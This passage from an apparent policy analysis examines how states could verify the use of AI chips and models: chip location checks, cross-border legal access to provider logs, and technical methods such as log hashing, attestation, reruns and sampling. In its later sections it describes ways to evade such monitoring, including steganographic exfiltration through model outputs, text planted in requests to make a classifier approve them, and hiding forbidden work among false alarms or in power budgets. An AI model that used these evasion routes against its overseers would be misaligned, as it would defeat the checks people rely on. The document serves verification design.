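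The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, such as inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. On 3 December the location requirement was still before Congress and might become part of the annual defence bill, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

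In the signal method, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored in its hardware. The server measures how long the round trip takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can delay the answer, but this only makes the chip look further away. If the chip does not answer, it may be in China, or it may be switched off in a Singapore warehouse.

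The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not answer a request to confirm his account.

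CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, takes a position between the two. It judges signal-based checks feasible at a significant cost, and expects them to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it warns that policymakers have given too little attention to the checks' shortcomings, and it recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads.

Those inspections may be easy to prepare for, because a data centre that knew the date could borrow chips for the day. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits and does not require surprise visits, though Rehman claims no legal expertise.

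### What a visit to a data centre can show

If an officer visits a data centre in Malaysia and finds all 4,000 chips on the export licence, with the right serial numbers, the check is favourable. Half of those chips may have spent the night running a model that translated intercepted phone calls for a foreign army before switching to video recommendations by morning, but they would look the same to the officer either way. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same point about a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

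The officer can ask for customer lists and job records, which might well expose a careless operator. But the operator wrote those records, and the serial numbers don't confirm them. Technical methods for checking the work done on a chip are a separate subject and much less developed.

The United States faces this problem with chips it has agreed to sell to China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, argue that allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 helps Chinese companies make up for a shortage of computing power. The Bureau's January 2026 rule for such sales requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export, and limits China to no more than half the volume sold to American customers. Officials can check both conditions from shipping and laboratory records. The rule also forbids military use and requires buyers to screen their own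 remote customers. Once the chips are running in China, American officials have to rely mainly on the buyer for evidence that these two requirements are being met.

### Machine tools and models

End-use checks work best on goods like machine tools. In 1994 the United States let the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas sell used machine tools to China for building civil airliners. Six of them went to a factory in Nanchang that also made cruise missiles. The company found out the next year and told the Commerce Department, and the tools were eventually moved to an approved factory in Shanghai. The controls failed to prevent the diversion, but it could be corrected because there were only six machines to find, and moving them left none of them in Nanchang.

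| | Machine tool | AI chip | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Requires a factory | Requires one of the world's most advanced factories | Takes minutes and costs almost nothing |
| Location | Heavy, and some tools lock themselves if anyone moves them | Fits in a suitcase, but is in only one place | Can be in a thousand places at once |
| Changing task | Takes new tooling and hours of work | Takes seconds | Takes seconds |
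| Traces of past work | Wear, scrap metal and finished parts | Almost none | None |
| Recovery | Possible once somebody finds it | Possible once somebody finds it | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone |

Finding a machine tool in the approved workshop shows that it is not in a missile factory, but finding a model on the approved server doesn't show whether there are copies elsewhere. An inspection also reveals less about how a model was used between visits, because a model can change uses faster than a workshop can switch from airliner parts to missile parts and back, and would probably leave less evidence.

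The legal side of end-use checks is easier to apply to AI. A provider that delivers weights to a customer's own computers could require the customer to declare every site and organisation that will use the model. The contract could give an inspector the right to visit and to see usage logs. It could also copy the 2022 rule, so that a customer who postponed a visit for 60 days would lose support, and after another 60 days would stop getting new versions. The old model would still work, but models improve so fast that many customers would miss the new versions within months.

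A refusal to allow a check would be harder to interpret for AI than for most goods. A company that won't show an officer a lathe has probably sold or moved it, but a bank or an army that won't show its AI logs may just be protecting its secrets. Even the legal requirement to allow checks could not be applied to people who download open-weight models, because they don't apply for a licence or give an address.

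### Do partial checks deter?

Supporters of end-use checks argue that officials do not need to visit every buyer, because the possibility of a check gives buyers a reason to comply. The strength of that deterrent depends heavily on how often officials check. If they checked 1% of shipments at random, an importer with 100 shipments would have a 63% chance of at least one check. At the rate in the China audit, the chance would be about 0.7%. Officials do not choose at random, so a suspicious importer is more likely to be checked than these figures suggest, while an inconspicuous front company may be less likely.

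The inspector general concluded that such low coverage gives no assurance that checks reduce the threat. The Bureau answered that almost 20% of its Russia-related checks had a result other than favourable, which it took as proof that they were effective. This shows that the specialists can find doubtful buyers, but not that the checks deter anyone else from breaking the rules. The inspector general found that the Bureau has no real way to measure deterrence.

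The share of the State Department's Blue Lantern checks with unfavourable results fell from more than a third in fiscal year 2024 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*) to 27% in 2025. The drop might be a sign of deterrence, but the department also began about 100 more checks than the year before, perhaps on less suspicious buyers, and refusals to cooperate rose from 32 to 55.

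Taxation provides better evidence. In a Danish experiment published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues sent randomly chosen taxpayers a letter warning of a possible audit. The recipients then declared more of the income that only they could report. The letters made no difference to income that employers and banks had already reported, where there was hardly any cheating to deter. A modest chance of inspection can evidently change behaviour, but third-party records work better.

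Taxpayers have bank accounts and homes that the state can seize. A company that depends on American chips or on the next version of Claude also has something to lose, and China's response to the 2022 rule suggests that such companies react. A military unit that already has the model's weights and enough chips has much less to lose from a failed check.

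## Would a rival state believe a provider's records?

An AI company's home government can usually forbid it from giving usage logs to a rival state, much as a Chinese ministry can block an end-use check in China by refusing to let the inspector in. The home government can often also read the logs without telling anyone, so the rival may be asking for evidence that its adversary has already seen.

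### Who can demand the logs?

A multinational may keep its logs in several countries. OpenAI (2026) explains in its policy on government requests that most users deal with a US company, while those in the European Economic Area and Switzerland deal with an Irish one. The servers may be in another country, since OpenAI lets some business customers choose the region where it stores their data.

In December 2013, a US judge in a drug investigation issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which were stored in a data centre in Dublin. Microsoft argued that an American warrant had no force there. The government answered that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, and the dispute led Congress to decide how much the location of data matters.

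Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case. The Act added *18 U.S.C. § 2713*, which requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the country. The Supreme Court then declared the case moot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

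Congress did not define "control", according to *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019). If an engineer in San Francisco can open a log in Frankfurt, a US court would probably find that the company controls it. The company would have a better argument against control if only a separate European subsidiary could open the log. US authorities can also serve an order on a European company's American subsidiary for any data the subsidiary controls, including data its parent holds abroad, according to Global Data Review (2019).

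Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that American police need a warrant for prompts and answers, because both count as the contents of communications. Intelligence agencies have broader powers over foreigners. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a secret court approves general procedures for up to a year, and the agencies can then order US providers to hand over the communications of non-Americans abroad. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

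Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but orders already in force bind providers until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). That will probably happen in March 2027. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that a company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day.

Outsiders learn very little about these orders. Anthropic reports that it received between 0 and 99 national security demands in 2024, so a reader cannot tell whether it received any.

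The CLOUD Act also lets some foreign investigators send orders directly to American companies, but only under agreements with what the U.S. Department of Justice calls trusted partners. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but China does not. Partners may not use the orders to target Americans, so even an ally could not use them to check what an American agency did with a model.

### Who can forbid their release?

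The U.S. Code's *Chapter 121* also generally forbids providers to disclose the contents of communications, including prompts, to anyone without the customer's consent. A US agency could consent to the release of its own prompts if secrecy rules allowed it. The ban on giving metadata to governments covers only American ones, so a provider could probably tell Beijing when an account was active, but not what its user typed.

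Article 48 of the EU's GDPR allows a foreign demand for personal data to be recognized or enforced only if an international agreement supports it. A company may still have another lawful ground for sending the data. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), the article does not apply when a US authority asks an American parent company for data and the parent then asks its Irish subsidiary for it. The subsidiary must still follow the GDPR's other rules on transfers.

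China's ban is broader. Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) forbids anyone in China to give data stored there, including metadata, to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval. An earlier draft covered only data that foreign authorities had requested, but the final version also stops companies from volunteering it (Global Law Office, 2021). A company that seriously breaches the law can be fined up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and lose its licence. The law does not name the authority that can give approval (Gibson Dunn, 2021).

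Article 35 of the same law requires companies to cooperate when China's security agencies need data. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 adds a general duty to support intelligence work and to keep its secrets.

### A request from Beijing

In April 2025 police in Harbin accused three US National Security Agency employees of hacking the Asian Winter Games. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to critical infrastructure but did not allege that anyone had used them against China. Suppose the Harbin police investigate an intrusion at a power company, find an OpenAI access key in the malware and want the account's logs.

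The U.S. Department of State's *Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2000) contains the agreement on criminal investigations that China and the United States signed that year. Under it, the Chinese Ministry of Justice would write to the US Attorney General, summarising the facts and describing the evidence it wanted. If an American agency was behind the intrusion, China would be revealing what it had discovered to the US government.

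China would also have to act quickly. If the police found the malware 20 days after the attack, OpenAI might delete the ordinary logs ten days later. The agreement allows China to make an urgent request in another form before the written one, so it could ask at once for the logs to be frozen. But a freeze lasts only 180 days even with a renewal, and a US presidential review group estimated in 2013 that requests for legal assistance took about ten months on average. The logs could be gone four months before an answer came, unless the Justice Department had obtained them in the meantime.

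The Attorney General may refuse a request that would harm American sovereignty, security or "other essential interests", or one that looks politically motivated. Before refusing, the United States must discuss whether it could help under certain conditions. If it still refuses, it must give reasons, but "security" would be enough. China would get the same answer if the National Security Agency had run the operation, if criminals had run it and the Justice Department distrusted the Harbin police, or if the logs exposed some unrelated secret.

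If the Justice Department agreed to help, it would normally need a warrant to get the prompts. China could then use the logs only for the case it had described, and would need American consent to publish them to support a wider accusation. If the operator was a US agency, the prompts would probably be classified, and the agreement lets either side withhold non-public government records.

The power company might try to sue the unknown hackers in an American court and subpoena OpenAI. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains that federal law likely prevents AI providers from releasing chats in response to a civil subpoena. Even if a judge disagreed, the US government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court when its disclosure would endanger national security.

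China could also write directly to OpenAI. The company answers some foreign legal demands itself, if US law and international human rights norms permit, and directs others to government channels. It normally notifies the user before disclosing anything. The Harbin police would probably get a few account details at best, and their request might alert the hackers.

### A request from Washington

If American investigators traced an intrusion to a DeepSeek account, the Attorney General would write to China's Ministry of Justice, since DeepSeek, under its privacy policy, stores users' data on servers in China. The ministry could refuse on the same grounds. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on International Mutual Legal Assistance* (2018) makes reciprocity a principle of such cooperation, so an earlier American refusal would give the ministry a precedent.

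DeepSeek would be less free than OpenAI to answer the accusation on its own. Even if its logs showed the accusation was wrong, it could not give them to the FBI without approval. If a Chinese intelligence agency had run the operation, DeepSeek would also be legally required to keep that secret.

The United States can apply stronger pressure because many Chinese companies need access to American markets. In 2019 a US appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that refused to hand over records in an investigation of North Korean finance. The banks argued that Chinese law required the United States to use the 2000 agreement, but the court accepted that doing so would probably be futile. A Chinese cloud company with an American subsidiary might face similar pressure. DeepSeek, which has little American business to lose, could more easily ignore an order.

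### Missing, altered or exempt

Even if one of these requests succeeded, the recipient might not believe the logs. It would first wonder what was missing. An operation that ran on a classified network or under a zero data retention contract may leave no records with the provider. An honest company can also miss a lot, as Microsoft did in its first review of the Israeli Ministry of Defense.

A rival might also suspect that someone had altered the logs. There is no publicly known case of a government forcing an AI company to do this, and Section 702 authorizes the government to obtain communications, not to falsify records. But companies have secretly served intelligence agencies before. In 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The company sold rigged machines to dozens of governments, which believed they were buying from a company in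 a neutral country.

Companies that resist government orders may have to do so in secret. Yahoo fought a US surveillance order in 2007 and 2008 and lost, but the public did not learn that Yahoo was the company involved until 2013. Before then, a rival state could not easily have told Yahoo apart from a company that had received no secret order.

There is good evidence for the remaining suspicion, that the provider's government has exempted itself from the rules. OpenAI's contract with the Department of War allows use for all lawful purposes within named limits, and the Department blacklisted Anthropic after Anthropic refused similar terms. If a contract permits an American cyber operation, the provider has no breach to report, even if its logs are complete. The state-linked hackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report were connected with Russia, China or Iran. American agencies may not have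 broken Anthropic's rules, but Beijing could hardly treat that list as neutral. China's Data Security Law likewise leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

Governments usually dismiss accusations from a rival's companies. In September 2026, US agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done. Beijing called the claims "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). In 2024, China's computer virus agency claimed that US agencies and companies had invented Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state, partly to win budgets and contracts. Washington also didn't accept the Chinese security company Qihoo 360's 2020 accusation that the CIA had hacked Chinese industries for 11 years.

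### Why the records are still useful

Companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass their own government. In 2022 Meta removed a network of fake accounts that had promoted American interests abroad, and linked it to people associated with the US military. An American company had little reason to invent that finding. A provider's admissions are therefore much stronger evidence than its denials, and a rival state can use them even if it trusts none of the provider's assurances.

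A provider that forged logs for Washington would also risk its business with foreign banks and ministries if the forgery came out. Resisting the government can even bring in customers. Pfefferkorn notes that downloads of Claude surged after Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon. But the supply-chain label showed how expensive resistance can be.

If a provider forged its records, a leak might well reveal it, because the forgery would probably involve engineers, lawyers and managers. Leaks exposed the Israeli phone archive and much of what is known about Project Nimbus. But a rival state would be unwise to rely on leaks, since the CIA kept its ownership of the encryption company Crypto AG secret for decades.

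States already act on other commercial evidence that they do not fully trust. The International Atomic Energy Agency buys satellite images to help it monitor nuclear sites. A government can cut off such evidence, as the US did in March 2025 when it suspended Ukraine's access to images it had been supplying from the American company Maxar. But a buyer can compare an American image with a French or Chinese one of the same building, whereas an AI provider's log usually has no independent duplicate, although the victim of a cyberattack may have matching records.

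### Could somebody else hold the logs?

Three arrangements would reduce the home government's control. The table compares how they deal with a rival's doubts.

| Arrangement | Missing logs | Altered logs | Exempt government use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign cloud in the rival's country | Helps only with use on that cloud | Makes foreign tampering harder | No help |
| Copies in a third country | The provider still chooses what to send | Exposes changes made after the copy | No help unless the government agrees |
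| Joint body with access | Helps if it can search every system | Lets examiners compare logs with other evidence | Helps only if the treaty covers military and intelligence use |

A sovereign cloud keeps data under one country's control, often with a local company running the machines. It can protect that country's users from foreign demands for their data, but only if the foreign supplier has no control over the cloud. In June 2025 a senior Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French data without French approval. A fully Chinese cloud might solve that problem for China's ministries, but it would hold no logs of what an American agency did on an American cloud, which is what Beijing would want to check.

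If copies of its logs were kept in a third country, the provider could not secretly rewrite them. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, tried to reassure foreign customers in a similar way by moving much of their data to Zurich and opening centres where outsiders could inspect its code. The United States still banned sales of its software in 2024, because the company remained subject to Russian jurisdiction. A Chinese official could raise the same objection to an American provider's archive in Switzerland, and could also distrust the Swiss location because the CIA had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to foreign governments.

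Bank data provides a precedent for joint access. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained records from the Virginia data centre of SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. Newspapers revealed this in 2006, and SWIFT later moved European messages out of the American centre. The United States then needed European cooperation to obtain them, and it signed an agreement with the European Union in 2010. Europol checks American requests for data, and overseers, including one the European Commission appoints, can review individual searches and block them.

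China and the United States could set up a similar body for AI logs. Chinese investigators would submit the time of an attack and the victim's network address, and examiners from both countries would report only whether a provider's logs contained a match. This would protect most customers' secrets, though either side might use repeated queries to learn about the other's operations. The SWIFT agreement also has an easier task, because it lets allies look for terrorists they both want to catch. For an AI body to answer China's question, the United States would have to let Chinese examiners search for American intelligence operations, and China would have to allow the same in return. If either country exempted its intelligence agencies, a report of "no match" would leave the accusation unresolved.

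## Could technical proof replace trust in the provider?

A joint US–Chinese body that searched AI logs would still need some assurance that the logs were genuine. Researchers have proposed using cryptography and special hardware to provide that assurance, so that a rival state would not have to trust the provider. They designed most of these methods for treaties on training and large-scale deployment, but some could also help check what AI systems are used for.

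Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared computing jobs ran as described, that those jobs obeyed the rules, that the declared machines did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared machines. A cheat will exploit whichever part is weakest. The evidence could come from six sources: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

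### Lodging fingerprints of the log

A hash is a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, that a standard formula computes from data of any size. The same data always produce the same hash, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different sets of data with the same hash.

Suppose Washington let an American provider send Beijing a hash of every log entry at the end of each day. The provider would first add a secret random number to each entry so that Chinese inspectors couldn't identify short prompts by hashing guesses. The hashes would then reveal nothing about the content. If the inspectors obtained an entry a year later, they could hash it and check whether the result matched the original hash.

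The provider could even send a single hash a day. It would hash the entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until only one hash remained. To prove later that a particular entry was among a million others, it would need to show only that entry and about 20 hashes.

A match proves that nobody has changed the entry since the provider lodged the hash, but not that the entry was true or that the provider logged every request. To cover requests the provider doesn't log, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every link between the data centre and the outside world. The device would hash the traffic and send inspectors only the hashes. An optical splitter would give the data centre's owner a copy of everything the inspectors received, so the owner could check that no secrets were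 leaking.

The owner would have to keep the original traffic for as long as the agreement required, which would be hard to reconcile with zero data retention. The owner might also try to send out the results of undeclared work by hiding them in traffic that looks innocent. The device makes this harder by overwriting spare fields in the data packets with random numbers that both sides generate together, and by releasing packets on a fixed schedule.

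But a model's answers can themselves carry a hidden message, because running the same request twice may not give exactly the same words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token could still get through. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, that would add up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

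Hashing is an old and reliable technique, so providers could start lodging hashes almost immediately. The device that would make the record complete is much further from ready. Its designers have a software simulation that runs at about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. They expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

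### Attesting which model ran

Apple's private cloud already offers its users attestation, which could also show inspectors which model ran. The chip starts only with approved system software, which computes a hash of the model and its code and signs the hash with the chip's secret key. Inspectors can compare the signed hash with a list of approved models.

The same method could show that an agreed filter was checking every request, but the signed statement would not show what customers used the AI for. A treaty requiring providers to run a particular filter would therefore be easier to verify than one forbidding customers to use AI for targeting.

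Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced chips with features of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute has used some of them to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology non-profit. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Anyone who extracted the secret key could sign false statements.

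A rival would also have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify chips during design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The American and Chinese governments would each have good reason to worry about a chip from the other's country.

### Rerunning a sample of requests

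Once the provider has submitted its hashes, inspectors can pick some records at random and have someone rerun the declared model on the recorded requests. If the answers match, the model probably produced them. If they don't, the provider may have used a different model or invented the record.

Answers from an honest provider can also fail to match. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding and eventually the words. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes software that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step. It predicted the exact outputs of four types of Nvidia chip. The provider would have to record details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. A check could then give a simple pass or fail,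 and the provider could no longer hide messages in small differences between answers.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) makes reruns central to its plan for inspections between rivals. One critic objected that every component would have to stay exactly repeatable and that any software update could break this. Cankaya answered that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, as does DeepSeek's V4. The critic accepted the point for inference but not for training. Checks on end use mostly concern inference, so the method remains fairly sound for this purpose.

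A zero-knowledge proof would let the provider show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the request or the weights. These proofs are slow. In one test, an Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. But inspectors need proofs for only a sample of records. Cankaya calculates that 100 of these chips, out of a fleet of 200,000, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the records were false.

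The two states could also rerun requests inside a sealed enclosure that one of them controls. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, compares versions of this approach with zero-knowledge proofs and outlines a plan for a prototype.

All these methods test whether a record is accurate. If an officer asks a model to rank targets and the provider logs the request honestly, the rerun will match the log.

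### An agreed classifier in a jointly trusted data centre

A person or program has to examine the content of requests to find forbidden ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre whose hardware and code both states have checked. It would take in confidential records and release only an answer in an agreed form.

Cankaya would build a small version inside the inspected data centre from three groups of machines, one trusted by the inspected state, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. All three groups would run the same check, with no connection to the outside, and compare their results before releasing anything. There is a precedent in nuclear arms control, where researchers built CIVET, which analyses radiation readings from a warhead but shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

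The two states would have to agree on what to look for and on a classifier to find it. A language model could judge meaning better than a list of keywords, but an operator might plant text in a request telling the model to approve it. One proposed protocol allows only four answers (true, false, unsure or error) to limit the damage a manipulated or dishonest inspector could do. Cankaya still considers resistance to such tricks an open research question. The machines would also need extremely tight security, because they would handle model weights and customers' data, and even a few leaked bits might matter.

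Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that a computer can test whether a rule is being followed. A classifier in a data centre that all sides trust would still receive only the text of the translated phone call, as the provider's own classifier does.

### How many records must inspectors check?

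Suppose a share f of the records is forbidden. The chance that one randomly chosen record is permitted is 1 − f, and the chance that n of them are all permitted is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one forbidden record is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of records that is forbidden | Records checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 95% |
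| 1 in a million | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 95% |

A sample of 3,000 works as well for a billion records as for a million. This makes sampling very good at catching a state that secretly devotes a noticeable share of a data centre to forbidden work, but it is poor at catching rare uses. In the earlier illustration, 10 out of 100 million daily conversations were gravely harmful. Inspectors who checked 3,000 conversations would have a 0.03% chance of finding a harmful one, and they would need to check about 30 million for a 95% chance.

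The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every forbidden record they check. This is reasonable for a false record, which fails when somebody reruns it, but much less reasonable for a forbidden use. If the classifier recognised only one forbidden record in ten, the 95% chance in the table would fall to 26%. For the translated phone call, the chance would be close to zero however many records the inspectors checked.

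If all the forbidden work runs on undeclared machines, none of it appears in the records that inspectors can sample. They then have no chance of finding a violation, even if they check every record.

### The problem of false alarms

As with a provider's own classifiers, most alarms would be false if forbidden records were rare.

Readers of Cankaya's proposal objected that a cheater could get away with violations even when they were sampled, by keeping them rare enough to look like the usual false alarms. Inspectors would gradually learn to dismiss them.

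Cankaya's main argument for sampling is that a state that wants to cheat in secret fails if it is caught even once, so a severe penalty may deter it even when the chance of detection is modest. This works well for a failed rerun, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a classifier's flag doesn't prove cheating. Cankaya acknowledges that treating every technical error as a violation would soon destroy an agreement. He proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its typical mistakes, and agreeing on a procedure in which the inspected state discloses more at each step until the cause is clear.

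Baker and colleagues suggest similar steps. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, then investigate the particular case, and later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause in computing. This is a better reply because inspectors would treat a flag as the start of an inquiry. It would probably work for a commercial data centre, but an army might refuse to explain a flagged request whether or not it had broken the rules.

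Inspectors could avoid many false alarms by choosing rules that need little judgement, such as a list of models that a data centre may run. They could also rescreen old records as classifiers improved, because the lodged hashes would prevent the owner from changing those records. An owner who wanted to cheat would then have to fool future classifiers as well as the current one.

### Hidden work and hidden machines

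Even a declared data centre could do undeclared work. Inspectors could try to detect it by measuring the power the chips use and comparing it with what the declared jobs should need. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested how much this could reveal on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. A deliberately deceptive schedule could hide at least 41%. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9% in the most restricted case.

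If that last figure held for a data centre with 10,000 chips, the owner could still hide the work of 590 of them. That is few compared with the largest training runs, but enough to fill more than 70 eight-chip servers, each able to run a trillion-parameter model. A margin that might be acceptable in a treaty on training could therefore hide a great deal of forbidden use.

Prototype work in 2026 has mostly focused on what kind of computing a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses measurements of the electric current in an Nvidia H200, including recordings in which training was hidden among declared inference. Amodo Design, which supplied the equipment, writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that one example of a claim worth proving is that a set of chips is doing only inference. Chips running a targeting system would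 pass that test, because they would be doing only inference.

Undeclared machines are a harder problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes monitoring devices for AI chips, but acknowledges that they provide no information about data centres without them and that governments might continue an AI race in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how satellite images can help find large sites. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory, because a secret data centre may be hard to detect and several small ones can work together.

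Neither approach would find every machine capable of running a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement. They could be used this way for inference, since a good laptop can run a smaller model. Somebody would also have to receive the inventories. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, gives a hardware version of the nuclear inspectors' material lists a low feasibility rating for now, because there is no central body that could demand one.

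### Would declared data centres cover the most dangerous uses?

The case for concentrating on declared data centres starts from the scale of advanced AI. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that the most advanced systems need so much computing that the space and equipment it takes up can be detected. Some forbidden uses would also need a lot of chips, such as a state running thousands of hacking agents at once or a propaganda operation that converses with millions of people.

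This approach works best if the model's weights never leave the monitored machines, as Scher and Thiergart recommend, because inspectors have to know about all inference with the model. Baker and colleagues think chip security features and network taps might then cover even small-scale use, because they could show that the model had stayed on monitored chips.

The argument against relying on technical proof is that many dangerous uses are small. Baker and colleagues designed their system for thousands of advanced chips running for months, and concluded that states could eventually become confident of compliance at that scale. They acknowledge that a leading model might be dangerous without being deployed so widely, and that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, but they are less dependable when only a few people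 know the secret.

Military use adds a political obstacle. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on AI-enabled weapons can be verified only to a very limited extent today, and to a limited extent after five years of work. Weapons move around, and inspecting one closely enough to learn how its software behaves could expose military secrets. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about military computing in data centres, provided that a state agrees to declare it and to let the jointly trusted machines examine its records.

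The first view is more convincing for large operations that depend on the newest closed models. Even there, the advantage may be brief, since the best open-weight models are only a few months behind. Baker and colleagues accept that violations will become easier as chips and algorithms improve, and see verification partly as a way to give defenders time to prepare. The second view is more convincing for targeting. An army can use an old model on one undeclared server to translate intercepted calls and pass the results to a strike cell, and none of these methods would detect it.
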